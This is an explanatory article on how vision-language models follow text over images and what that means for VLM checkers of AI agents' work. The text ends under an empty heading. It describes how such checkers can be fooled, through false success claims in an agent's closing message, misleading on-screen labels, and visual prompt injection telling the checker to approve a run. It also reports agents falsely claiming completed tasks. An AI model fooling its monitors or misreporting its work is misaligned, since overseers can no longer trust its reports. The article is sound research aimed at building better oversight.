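# Text dominance in vision-language models and its risks for image-based oversight

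## What it means to follow text instead of the picture

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can answer a question about how many buses are in a photograph of a street. Companies and public bodies have begun to use VLMs to check whether a scanned form is in order, what happened in a video, or whether another AI system did the work it was told to do. Image-based oversight means using a model to check events, work or documents from screenshots, scans, photographs or video.

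Image-based oversight assumes that the model's answer depends on the image, and often it does. Text dominance occurs when the model instead answers according to text, or expectations learned from text, that the image contradicts.

### How a VLM takes in an image

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides their work into encoding, reasoning and decoding. In encoding, the software cuts the image into a grid of small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A neural network called the vision encoder then revises each vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch of red also carries some information about the sign it belongs to. A smaller connecting network converts the results into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called visual tokens, the counterpart of the word fragments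 (tokens) into which a language model splits text.

The grid is fairly fine. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide, Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so a full-size screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 69 × 39 = 2,691 visual tokens on the newer models. Older models shrink the screenshot first and produce 1,560 tokens. Many OpenAI models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Some models also merge patches into fewer tokens. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model from Alibaba that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 reduces 4,096 patches to 256 tokens. An error notice of 280 by 56 pixels would cover about twenty of the 2,691 patches in the full-size screenshot, or less than one per cent.

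Next, the visual tokens join the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the Qwen 2.5 VL models place patch vectors in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Training on images from the start does not change this step. Qwen3.5 was trained on text, images and video together, and *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same insertion of visual tokens into the text.

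The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token,

p(next token | answer so far, text input, visual tokens),

and picks from the likely ones. The visual tokens appear in that expression, but nothing in it fixes how much they count. If the text input already makes "yes" very probable, the model can answer "yes" with hardly any contribution from the picture, and the sentence that comes out will look the same as one that rests on the picture.

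### Who uses these models as inspectors

Much of the research concerns VLMs that inspect other AI systems. A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer by itself, looking at the screen, clicking and typing until it stops and reports. Each run leaves a trajectory, a record of the agent's screenshots, actions and statements, and someone has to decide from that record whether the run succeeded. Programmers can write a script to check a particular task, but *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) points out that such scripts cover only a handful of curated tasks and that human reviewers cannot keep up either. Labelling the paper's 1,019 trajectories took roughly 800 hours of human work. Developers therefore increasingly use VLMs to judge trajectories, both to score agents and to supply the reward signal that trains them.

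A judge is a model that rates an answer or a run. A verifier is the system that decides whether an agent completed its task. It is often built around a judge, with other parts that might write a list of criteria or choose which screenshots the judge sees. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes a trajectory as (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. It defines a verifier as a function that takes the user's goal and the trajectory and returns, in the simplest case, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

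Few VLM judges see only images. When Sun and colleagues compared 27 VLMs as judges, their standard set-up gave each one the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, so the agent being judged had written much of the evidence.

AI systems are also used to examine documents and street scenes. Anthropic lists dense documents and screenshots among the uses that justify high-resolution images, but warns customers to review the model's readings when the stakes are high. *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied off-the-shelf VLMs to images of laboratory results. Police forces increasingly use AI to help analyse body-camera recordings, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026). *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*, from Harvard's Data-Smart City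 Solutions, describes two cities that use cameras and vision-language AI to find abandoned cars and breaches of local codes.

### Four routes from a failed payment to a pass

Suppose a company tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent opens the payment portal, fills in the amount and presses the button, but the bank rejects the transfer. The last screenshot shows a notice that reads "payment failed", but the agent reports in its closing message that it has paid the invoice. A VLM then checks the run using the instruction, the list of actions, the closing message and the last few screenshots. It should mark the run as failed, but there are at least four ways text could lead it to pass the run.

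A model can follow text instead of the picture even when the question is the only text it gets. Its language prior is the answer it would favour from the question and its training alone, before it uses the image. People who fill in a payment form and press the button have usually paid, so a model trained on a lot of writing about payments will lean towards "yes" before it uses any screenshot. If the twenty-odd patches with the error notice don't shift that prior enough, the checker passes the run. People do this too. One of the human annotators who worked with Rosset and colleagues gave an agent credit for a list of services at a parcel shop because they sounded like what such shops offer. The annotator later went back to the screenshots, found that none of them showed those services, and admitted to "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge".

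The second route is text supplied with the image, such as the agent's closing message. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) treats each input as an image I, a supplied text T and a question Q, and distinguishes three sorts of T. Matching text is sufficient by itself to reach the right answer. Corrupted text is equally relevant and sufficient, but leads to a wrong answer. Irrelevant text has no bearing on the question. "The invoice has been paid" is matching text if the payment went through and corrupted text if it failed. A checker cannot simply ignore what agents write, because their statements are often true and can record things that the last few screenshots omit. It needs a rule for which source takes precedence when they conflict. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built follows the screenshot when it disagrees with the agent's claim. Sun and colleagues warn their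 judges in the prompt that the action history may wrongly claim success, but such a warning does not guarantee the right verdict. In one of their cases, the task required a particular command in a terminal window, and the judge accepted the agent's narration even though the command never appeared on the screen.

Words inside the image can also mislead. A checker can't simply ignore all writing on screens, because it would then miss the "payment failed" notice, so it has to work out what each piece of writing is evidence of. Suppose the portal shows a row of steps along the top of the page, and the last, "Payment complete", is greyed out because the user has not reached it. A checker on this third route reads the label as a fact about the transaction. A person can tell from the grey that it isn't, but OpenAI lists text whose colours or styles vary among the things its models may struggle to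 understand. Nobody designed that label to deceive. Researchers call it a typographic attack when someone deliberately puts misleading words in an image or scene and a model takes them as a fact about what is shown.

The fourth route is visual prompt injection, in which the checker obeys text placed in an image or on a screen as an instruction. For example, the page might contain text telling any model that reads it to approve the run. Unlike a checker misled by a label, as on the third route, this checker may understand correctly that the payment failed and still pass the run, because it follows the injected instruction instead of the operator's. This can happen because the VLM's language model receives the operator's instructions and the contents of the screenshot in one sequence.

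A checker can wrongly pass a run for reasons other than text dominance. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types the correct spreadsheet formula but closes the window before the program has saved the file. Every frame of that run looks right, so a checker that passes it has followed the pictures, and catching the error requires checking the file. In the invoice case, the decisive evidence was on the screen.

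### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge that returns pass or fail can make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers or failed runs that the judge passes. Passing the unpaid invoice is a false acceptance. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers or successful runs that the judge fails.

Text dominance can cause both false acceptances and false rejections. If the payment had gone through but the agent had written that something seemed to have gone wrong, a checker that followed the message would have rejected a successful run. After a false rejection, someone checks again or, at worst, the agent pays the supplier twice, but a false acceptance leaves the invoice unpaid and gives nobody a reason to check. If the verdict also serves as a training reward, the agent is rewarded for reporting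 a payment that never happened.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two errors in proportions that depend on the runs. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, then

accuracy = 1 − [p × false rejection rate + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate].

If an agent pays 95 of every 100 invoices, a checker that passes every run is 95% accurate but catches no failures. Conversely, Sun and colleagues assembled a set of hard cases in which about 70% of the runs had failed, so a judge that failed every run would score about 70%. They call raw accuracy a trap on this set for that reason, and also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes passed and the share of failures caught. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50% on that measure.

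Published results show how much a single number can leave out. Rosset and colleagues put a newer model in the judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of website tasks. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared an ordinary VLM judge with a verifier that generates its own checks, using phone tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark.

| Study | Judge or verifier | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
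| Rosset and colleagues | WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 24% |
| Rosset and colleagues | WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| *VeriCUA* | VLM judge | 78.4% | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| *VeriCUA* | Verifier with generated checks | 82.4% | 16.9% | 15.2% |

The newer model changed the WebVoyager judge from lenient to strict and made it slightly more accurate. The rates imply that about 80 of the 140 runs had succeeded and about 60 had failed. The judge therefore went from passing about 27 failed runs to passing about 6, and from rejecting about 19 successful runs to rejecting about 35. On AndroidWorld, the more accurate system had the higher accuracy because it rejected fewer successful runs, but it passed a slightly larger share of the failed ones. Someone who wanted to guard against unpaid invoices would have reason to prefer the less accurate system, though only slightly.

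### Failures with and without an adversary

The first two routes don't require bad intent. The agent that reports a payment may be wrong about it, and agents make this kind of mistake rather often. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which the agents worked through text and software tools. In 616 of the 1,730 conversations that failed, the agent ended by claiming it had done what was asked, such as issuing a refund, when the database had no record of it.

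An agent can also wrongly report success when it is able to read the images that show it failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and examined their false reports of success. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera frames, which the agent had also received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model in a new context. The model could therefore read the evidence, which suggests that the problem was how the agent used it.

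An adversary can exploit the same routes. Deng and colleagues include a phishing test in which a model has to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's underlying code. The owner of a fraudulent page can exploit the second route by putting another brand's name in the code to evade detection. Words in the image can mislead by accident, like the greyed-out label, or by design. The fourth route is nearly always deliberate, although a checker could conceivably obey an instruction on a web page that was meant for human visitors.

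Whether someone is trying to deceive the checker affects how well a measured error rate predicts future errors. If nobody is, the checker's false acceptance rate on a fair sample of ordinary runs is a reasonable forecast of its later performance. But an attacker who can try repeatedly will look for an input that works and keep using it, so a low average on ordinary runs is little evidence that the checker will resist attack. An agent trained on a judge's verdicts falls somewhere between these cases. Even if it has no intent to deceive, training will tend to produce more confident closing messages if they make the judge more likely to pass a run.

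All four routes end in the same wrong verdict, so researchers try to tell them apart by changing the model's input. They remove the image, supply text that contradicts it, or put words into it as false facts or instructions. Other studies leave the input unchanged and compare a judge's verdicts with human labels or with the state of the machine after the run. Others test VLMs on the kinds of documents and camera footage they would process in practice.

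## Tests that take the image away

If a model can answer a question about a picture without seeing it, the answer must have come from somewhere else. Researchers have applied this test to visual question answering (answering written questions about images) for about a decade. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) describes the history as a cat-and-mouse game. The original VQA dataset of 2015 had strong language priors, so models could score well by giving the most common answer to each type of question. Its 2017 successor, VQAv2, paired every question with two images that had different answers. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer both times and gets at least one wrong. In 2018, VQA-CP changed the mix of answers between training and test, so that habits learned in training would mislead the model in the test. The pattern continued with MMMU,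 a set of college-level exam questions with pictures, and its stricter successor MMMU-Pro, which leaves out questions that text-only models could solve.

Madaan and colleagues then measured how much of the problem remained in 23 benchmarks. They replaced each image with one from another question and took the majority answer of three open models from the Cambrian-1 family. The models still beat random chance by 26% on GQA, 17.5% on ScienceQA and 11.35% on MMMU. Only four of the 23 benchmarks required the question and the image together. Two of those, POPE and MME, ask questions with opposite answers about the same image, much like the 2017 remedy.

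### Descriptions of images that were never sent

These older tests count right answers. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford study, also examined what models write when the image is missing. It defines a mirage as a response that describes an image nobody supplied and gives no sign of doubt. In an ordinary hallucination, the model has received an image but adds a false detail when describing it.

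Phantom-0 consists of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and floor plans. The researchers sent models the questions with no image and no other instructions. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. It averaged over 60% across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

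The details could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Mirages became more common when the researchers told the models to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", an instruction that sounds like a safeguard. Most models then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Instructions of this kind are common in evaluations. The consumer apps noticed missing images more often than the same companies' APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls a model. But adding a line that said the message had one attachment raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels.

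The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, with a prompt that said an image was attached when none was. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease much more often, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent treatment. A checker that receives no screenshot may therefore not fall back on a safe or neutral verdict.

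### The mirage score

The mirage rate counts confident descriptions, whether or not the answer is right. Asadi and colleagues use a separate measure, the mirage score, for how much of a model's benchmark accuracy survives without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

One study tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, two of them made of videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The average share kept on each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

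Random guessing can raise the mirage score on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gets 60% with images and 45% without. Its mirage score is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. If each question has four options, random guessing gets 25%, and subtracting that from both figures gives (45 − 25) ÷ (60 − 25) = 20 ÷ 35 = 0.57. Readers can apply the same correction to the study's results for three of the models, because it lists how many questions they answered correctly without images. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, and the other two benchmarks have five.

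| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
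| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

These figures are less dramatic than the headline average. They also seem to conflict with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded what the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, the images added 36.7 points to a base of 32.1. Still, a model that could get nothing from the text would score about zero without images after the correction, and none of these models does.

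How much accuracy a model keeps without images depends at least as much on the benchmark as on the model. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from the InternVL3, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families on nine benchmarks. On MMMU, the models averaged 46.5% with images and 42.7% without, a mirage score of 0.92. On CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a photograph, they averaged 78.6% with images and 9.5% without, a score of 0.12. Over all nine benchmarks, the models' "visual dependence", which is one minus the mirage score, was 68–75%. They therefore kept only about a quarter to a third of their accuracy without images, while Asadi and colleagues' models kept most of theirs. Short answers about particular photographs are much harder to guess than answers to exam questions with listed options.

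### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The base model was about nine months older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

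Unlike the radiologists, the small model had learned from 100,000 examples which answers tend to go with which wordings. Its result shows that much can be inferred about the answers from the wording of the questions alone, so a high score on these questions is poor evidence of skill with X-rays.

Benchmark makers often look for leaks by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. That check may miss many leaks. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when the researchers told it to guess than when they sent the same questions without mentioning that the image was missing. Across 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, it did better without the warning in 23, worse in five and equally well in two.

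Asadi and colleagues think the model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if an image were present, and reasons more cautiously from the question when told to guess. They say that this account is inferential. It rests on one model, and an instruction to guess could also lower accuracy by changing how the model approaches the task. Either way, anyone who wants to measure how much of a test can be answered without the image should send the questions without warning the model that the image is missing.

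### Does the model ignore images it does receive?

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has it. Most people asked the colour of a fire engine in a photograph would say red without looking, but if they were shown the photograph and the fire engine was yellow, they would say yellow. Their success without the photograph shows only that they can guess the usual answer from the question. A mirage score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a model ignores the image 70% of the time.

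Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put the point mathematically. Call the question Q, the image V and the answer A, and write H for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Compare the best possible model that uses images with the best possible model that ignores them. On the usual training objective, the second is worse by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

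the amount by which the image reduces uncertainty once the question is known. If the question nearly settles the answer, the gap is close to zero, and neither training nor a test on such questions can tell the two models apart. That makes it possible for a model to ignore its images and still score well. It leaves open whether any real model does.

The better evidence comes from questions that can't be answered from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues propose finding them with B-Clean, which removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark. All three models had failed the remaining 428 MMMU-Pro questions without the image. With the image, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of them right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. Models that ignored the images would mostly have repeated their wrong answers,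 so these models were clearly using them.

The same procedure gave a much worse result for microscopy. On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2%, where random guessing would score about 20%. The images hardly helped, which could be because the models disregarded them or because they couldn't interpret them. The low scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Good use of images in one field is therefore weak evidence of good use in another.

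Medical studies that add images to written cases also find a benefit. The systematic review *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) found that models given both images and text consistently outperformed models given either alone. In *Vision-based diagnostic gain of ChatGPT-5 and gemini 2.5 pro*, a study of mouth lesions, adding images raised the accuracy of ChatGPT-5's first diagnosis by 30 percentage points in moderately difficult cases. Ahmed and colleagues gave five commercial models questions from ten domains and found that the gain from images ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points, which is too wide a range to support a general claim that VLMs either ignore images or use them.

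Fu and colleagues replaced the image with a short description written by another VLM, InternVL3-14B. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairs, accuracy was at least as high with the description as with the image. This shows how much of the information needed to answer a question can be put into words. It is only weak evidence about whether a model ignores images, since InternVL3-14B had to use the image to write the description. Descriptions can also introduce errors. In one example, a partly hidden small yellow cube was described as "cylindrical or rounded", and the tested model answered "cube" when given the image but "cylinder" when given the description. Giving a checker written summaries of screenshots to save money carries the same risk.

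In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs inside a model that it was answering without using an image it had received. They ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, on the same questions with and without the images. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response made with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer without the image, they labelled the response made with the image "non-mirage-like". They also reworded questions slightly to find pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's internal activations.

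With these matched pairs, a linear probe on one set of activations was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right about 60% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the label that the wording doesn't. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image were right 96–97% of the time, but the label was defined by comparing those two runs, which makes the high accuracy less surprising.

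Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that in a mirage, the model either answers directly from the text or builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. They present this as a hypothesis and call their evidence correlational. The mirage label also has the fire-engine problem, because a model that uses the image of a red fire engine to answer "red" will be labelled mirage-like if it would have given the same answer without the image.

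### Blank images, wrong images and missing screenshots

Researchers can take an image away by leaving it out, replacing it with a blank or random noise, or swapping in a picture that belongs to another question. If the image is left out, the model may detect that it is missing and behave differently for that reason. The blank-image control uses a blank image of the same size, so the visual tokens stay in place but carry no useful information, and the rest of the input is unchanged. Madaan and colleagues prefer swapped images because blank ones are unlike anything in ordinary use and can cause unpredictable behaviour. Fu and colleagues averaged the results for missing, white and noisy images.

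In October 2026 Ahmed and colleagues published tests of ten open models, including Gemma 3, InternVL3.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Across blank and wrong images, mirage rates ranged from 45% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88% for Idefics3-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate depended heavily on the replacement image. It was 73.9% with blank images, 37.5% with wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% with images from a different domain. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell with model size, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion.

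These rates are probably too high, as Ahmed and colleagues say. They had people label 420 responses, and the labelers found that about 40% of those their judge had flagged as mirages were not mirages. A judge that saw only the response, as in Asadi and colleagues' study, was wrong about slightly more than half of the responses it flagged. For example, it counted sensible answers about the wrong image as mirages. That mistake can't happen on Phantom-0, where there was no image to describe, but no human labels on that scale exist for the commercial models' responses there.

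A company could apply the blank-image control to the checker from the invoice example by running it once on the real screenshots and once on blank ones, with the agent's actions and closing message unchanged. If the checker passes a failed payment both times, the screenshots did not affect its verdict. Successful payments are less informative, because a checker will pass them whether it relies on the screenshots or on the closing message. The control should therefore include plenty of failed runs.

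Images can also be blank or missing by accident, for example when a screenshot fails to upload or a program drops it on the way to the model. The checker then has only the text, including the agent's claim that it paid the invoice. If it responds with a mirage, it will describe a confirmation page it never saw and pass the run. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in models' reasoning with and without images, so a reviewer who reads only the checker's explanation is unlikely to catch the error.

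Restricting the format of the verdict can make a model more likely to answer without the image. For *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts and counted how often the model still tried to answer. GPT-5.1 did so 34% of the time. The newer GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time, and 88.8% when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as giving only a whole number. OpenAI attributes this to the model putting the format ahead of declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which tests ways to detect mirages, uses a direct-answer prompt because it resembles ordinary use. A checker that may return only 1 or 0 likewise has no way to report that the screenshot is missing. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025,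 and newer models may behave differently.

Training can reduce the problem. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image or one of two kinds of wrong image, and taught them to answer only when the image was right. Mirage rates fell to between 3% and 18%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B also began to decline more often when the image was right, in 14.8% of cases on average, up from 2.6%. Training it only on examples with the right images raised its mirage rate from 45% to 96%. A company that fine-tunes a checker only on complete records could therefore make it worse at detecting incomplete ones.

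An ordinary program can catch missing and blank files by counting the images and rejecting any that are a single colour. An old screenshot of the same payment portal is harder to catch because it is a real image of the expected kind. Ahmed and colleagues' trained Qwen models still produced mirages on 24.4% of wrong images from the same domain, compared with 0.4% of blank ones. To catch an old screenshot, the program has to record when each screenshot was taken and which run it came from.

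## Experiments in which text and image disagree

A conflict experiment pairs an image with text that supports a different answer, to test which of the two a model follows. Tests without images can't show this, because they measure only what a model can answer from the text. A payment checker faces such a conflict if the screenshot reads "payment failed" and the agent's closing message lists the invoice as paid.

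### One question with three kinds of text

Deng and colleagues asked a model 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages, pairing each question in turn with correct, false and irrelevant text. GPT-4o wrote the correct and false text, and the irrelevant text came from random Wikipedia passages. A sentence before the text warned the model that the text might contain errors. The correct text matters because a model that ignored all text would do well on a test with only false text.

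To find out which source a model follows, the researchers first asked each question with the image alone and with the text alone, and kept the items on which the two answers differed. They then supplied both sources and compared the new answer with the earlier two. The text preference ratio is

share matching the text-only answer ÷ (share matching the text-only answer + share matching the image-only answer).

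The ratio excludes answers that match neither the text nor the image. If 45 of 100 answers match the text, 45 match the image and ten match neither, the ratio is 50%. A model can therefore have a modest ratio and still do badly. When given false text about photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29%, but its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 50.8%.

The table gives the results for false text. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

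| Model | Accuracy on photographs, no added text | Accuracy on photographs, false text | Ratio, photographs | Ratio, documents | Ratio, mathematics | Ratio, website brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% |
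| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| Phi3.5 | 75.7% | 35.2% | 74% | 41% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 68% | 83% | 68% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 74% | 87% | 81% | 41% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text" and conclude that open models show it more than proprietary ones. That holds for the two large proprietary models but not for the two small ones. On photographs, Claude Haiku followed false text more often than every open model except LLaVA-NeXT-7B. No open model in the study had more than 34 billion parameters, so the gap may have more to do with size than with whether the weights are public. Within the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio on photographs fell from 86% to 68% as model size increased.

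How often a model follows false text also depends on the task. GPT-4o did so in about half of the cases where the text conflicted with a mathematical figure, but in under 1% of cases in the phishing test, where the conflict was over a website's brand.

### Newer models and more insistent text

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its 4,026 test items come from about 800 images and fall into three levels. Level 1 pairs an odd image, such as an object in an unusual colour, with a neutral question. Level 2 pairs an ordinary image with a false statement. Level 3 pairs an odd image with a false statement that agrees with common sense, so the statement and the language prior both favour the wrong answer.

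The paper's results table shows a milder effect than the "visual collapse" it describes under this pressure. Levels 1 and 3 both use odd images, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the false statement's effect. Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy fell by about 4 points on multiple-choice questions and 9 points on open-ended ones. On multiple choice, GPT-5.1 barely changed (77.5% to 77.2%) and Gemini 3 Flash improved (92.1% to 95.4%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66.2% to 55.0%.

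Wang and colleagues also report a visual robustness score, the harmonic mean of accuracy A and resistance R, where R is the share of answers that avoid the false option:

score = 2AR ÷ (A + R).

Every correct answer also avoids the false option, so R is never lower than A and the score is never lower than accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and picks the false option 30% of the time has R = 70% and scores about 65%. The score gives partial credit for wrong answers other than the false option, which is reasonable for studying the influence of text but rates a checker too favorably.

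Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found much larger falls in accuracy in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. They selected 920 multiple-choice questions that all eleven models they tested had answered correctly, then continued each conversation with a message, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing for a wrong option. Each message used plain repetition, apparent reasoning, a claim of expertise or an appeal to emotion. After one round, average accuracy had dropped from 100% to 51.7%, which the paper reports as a fall of 48.2%.

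Models varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its answers and GPT-4o kept 69.9%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 27.4% and GPT-4o mini 16.3%. Accuracy on the original task was a poor predictor of how many answers a model kept. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GPT-4o both scored between 86% and 87% on the full pool of 2,000 questions, but after up to four rounds Qwen2.5-VL-3B retained 18.3% of its correct answers and GPT-4o retained 66.5%.

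Several choices made this a harsh test. Accuracy started at 100%, so it could only fall. The messages argued for the wrong option that the models had found most plausible, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The messages also came from the user. GPT-4o kept at least 79.6% of its answers against each of the three kinds of argument but only 26.4% against plain repetition, which contains the least evidence, so it seems to have been giving way to a user more than misjudging a source. A checker that reads an agent's closing message as part of a record isn't responding to a user, and the 48.2% shouldn't be taken as a forecast of its error rate.

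### Warnings, input order and further training

Telling the model to look at the image helps a little. When Deng and colleagues changed the instruction from "focus on the text" to "focus on the image", Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio fell from 16.8% to 14.2%. Zhang and colleagues warned their four proprietary models in the system prompt to examine the image and keep the answer consistent with it. Accuracy after one round rose by 4.4 to 8.6 points, though GPT-4o mini still ended at 22.9%.

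The order of the inputs also has an effect. Deng and colleagues found that Phi3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image, for all three kinds of text they used. They tested the effect of order on only this model, so a developer would have to check it on another model before relying on it there.

Further training worked much better. Deng and colleagues trained two open models on 1,000 examples, divided evenly between text-only questions, ordinary image questions, and image questions with correct, false and irrelevant text. On questions about photographs with false text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.8% to 82.7%. However, both models made less use of correct text, and Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with it fell from 92.8% to 87.0%. The gains were also uneven on tasks outside the training set. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy across the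 three kinds of text rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on website brands but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on mathematics.

Longer reasoning is a less certain remedy. *V-FAT* compares an ordinary and a "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B and finds the thinking version 2 to 3 points less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to justify the misleading text. Their own figures are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because adding a false statement to odd images lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 1.3 points for the thinking version and 6.0 points for the ordinary one.

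Other experiments let the model report the disagreement. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, gave models a balanced set of matching and conflicting pairs and allowed "mismatch" as an answer. They tried asking directly for mismatches, guiding the model through the two sources in steps, and a decomposed method in which one run gets only the image, another gets only the text and a third compares their answers. On questions about whether two points in a graph are connected, GPT-4o was right 67.6% of the time when asked directly and 81.3% with the decomposed method. On descriptions of where objects stand in a photograph, asking directly did better, at 76.3% against 68.7%. The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was near 50% on most tasks, which is about what guessing would score.

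A payment checker could use the decomposed method by judging the screenshots before it receives the closing message. The method depends on the checker reading the screenshots correctly in that first run. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that it worked only where the model did reasonably well with each source alone.

### When the task gets harder

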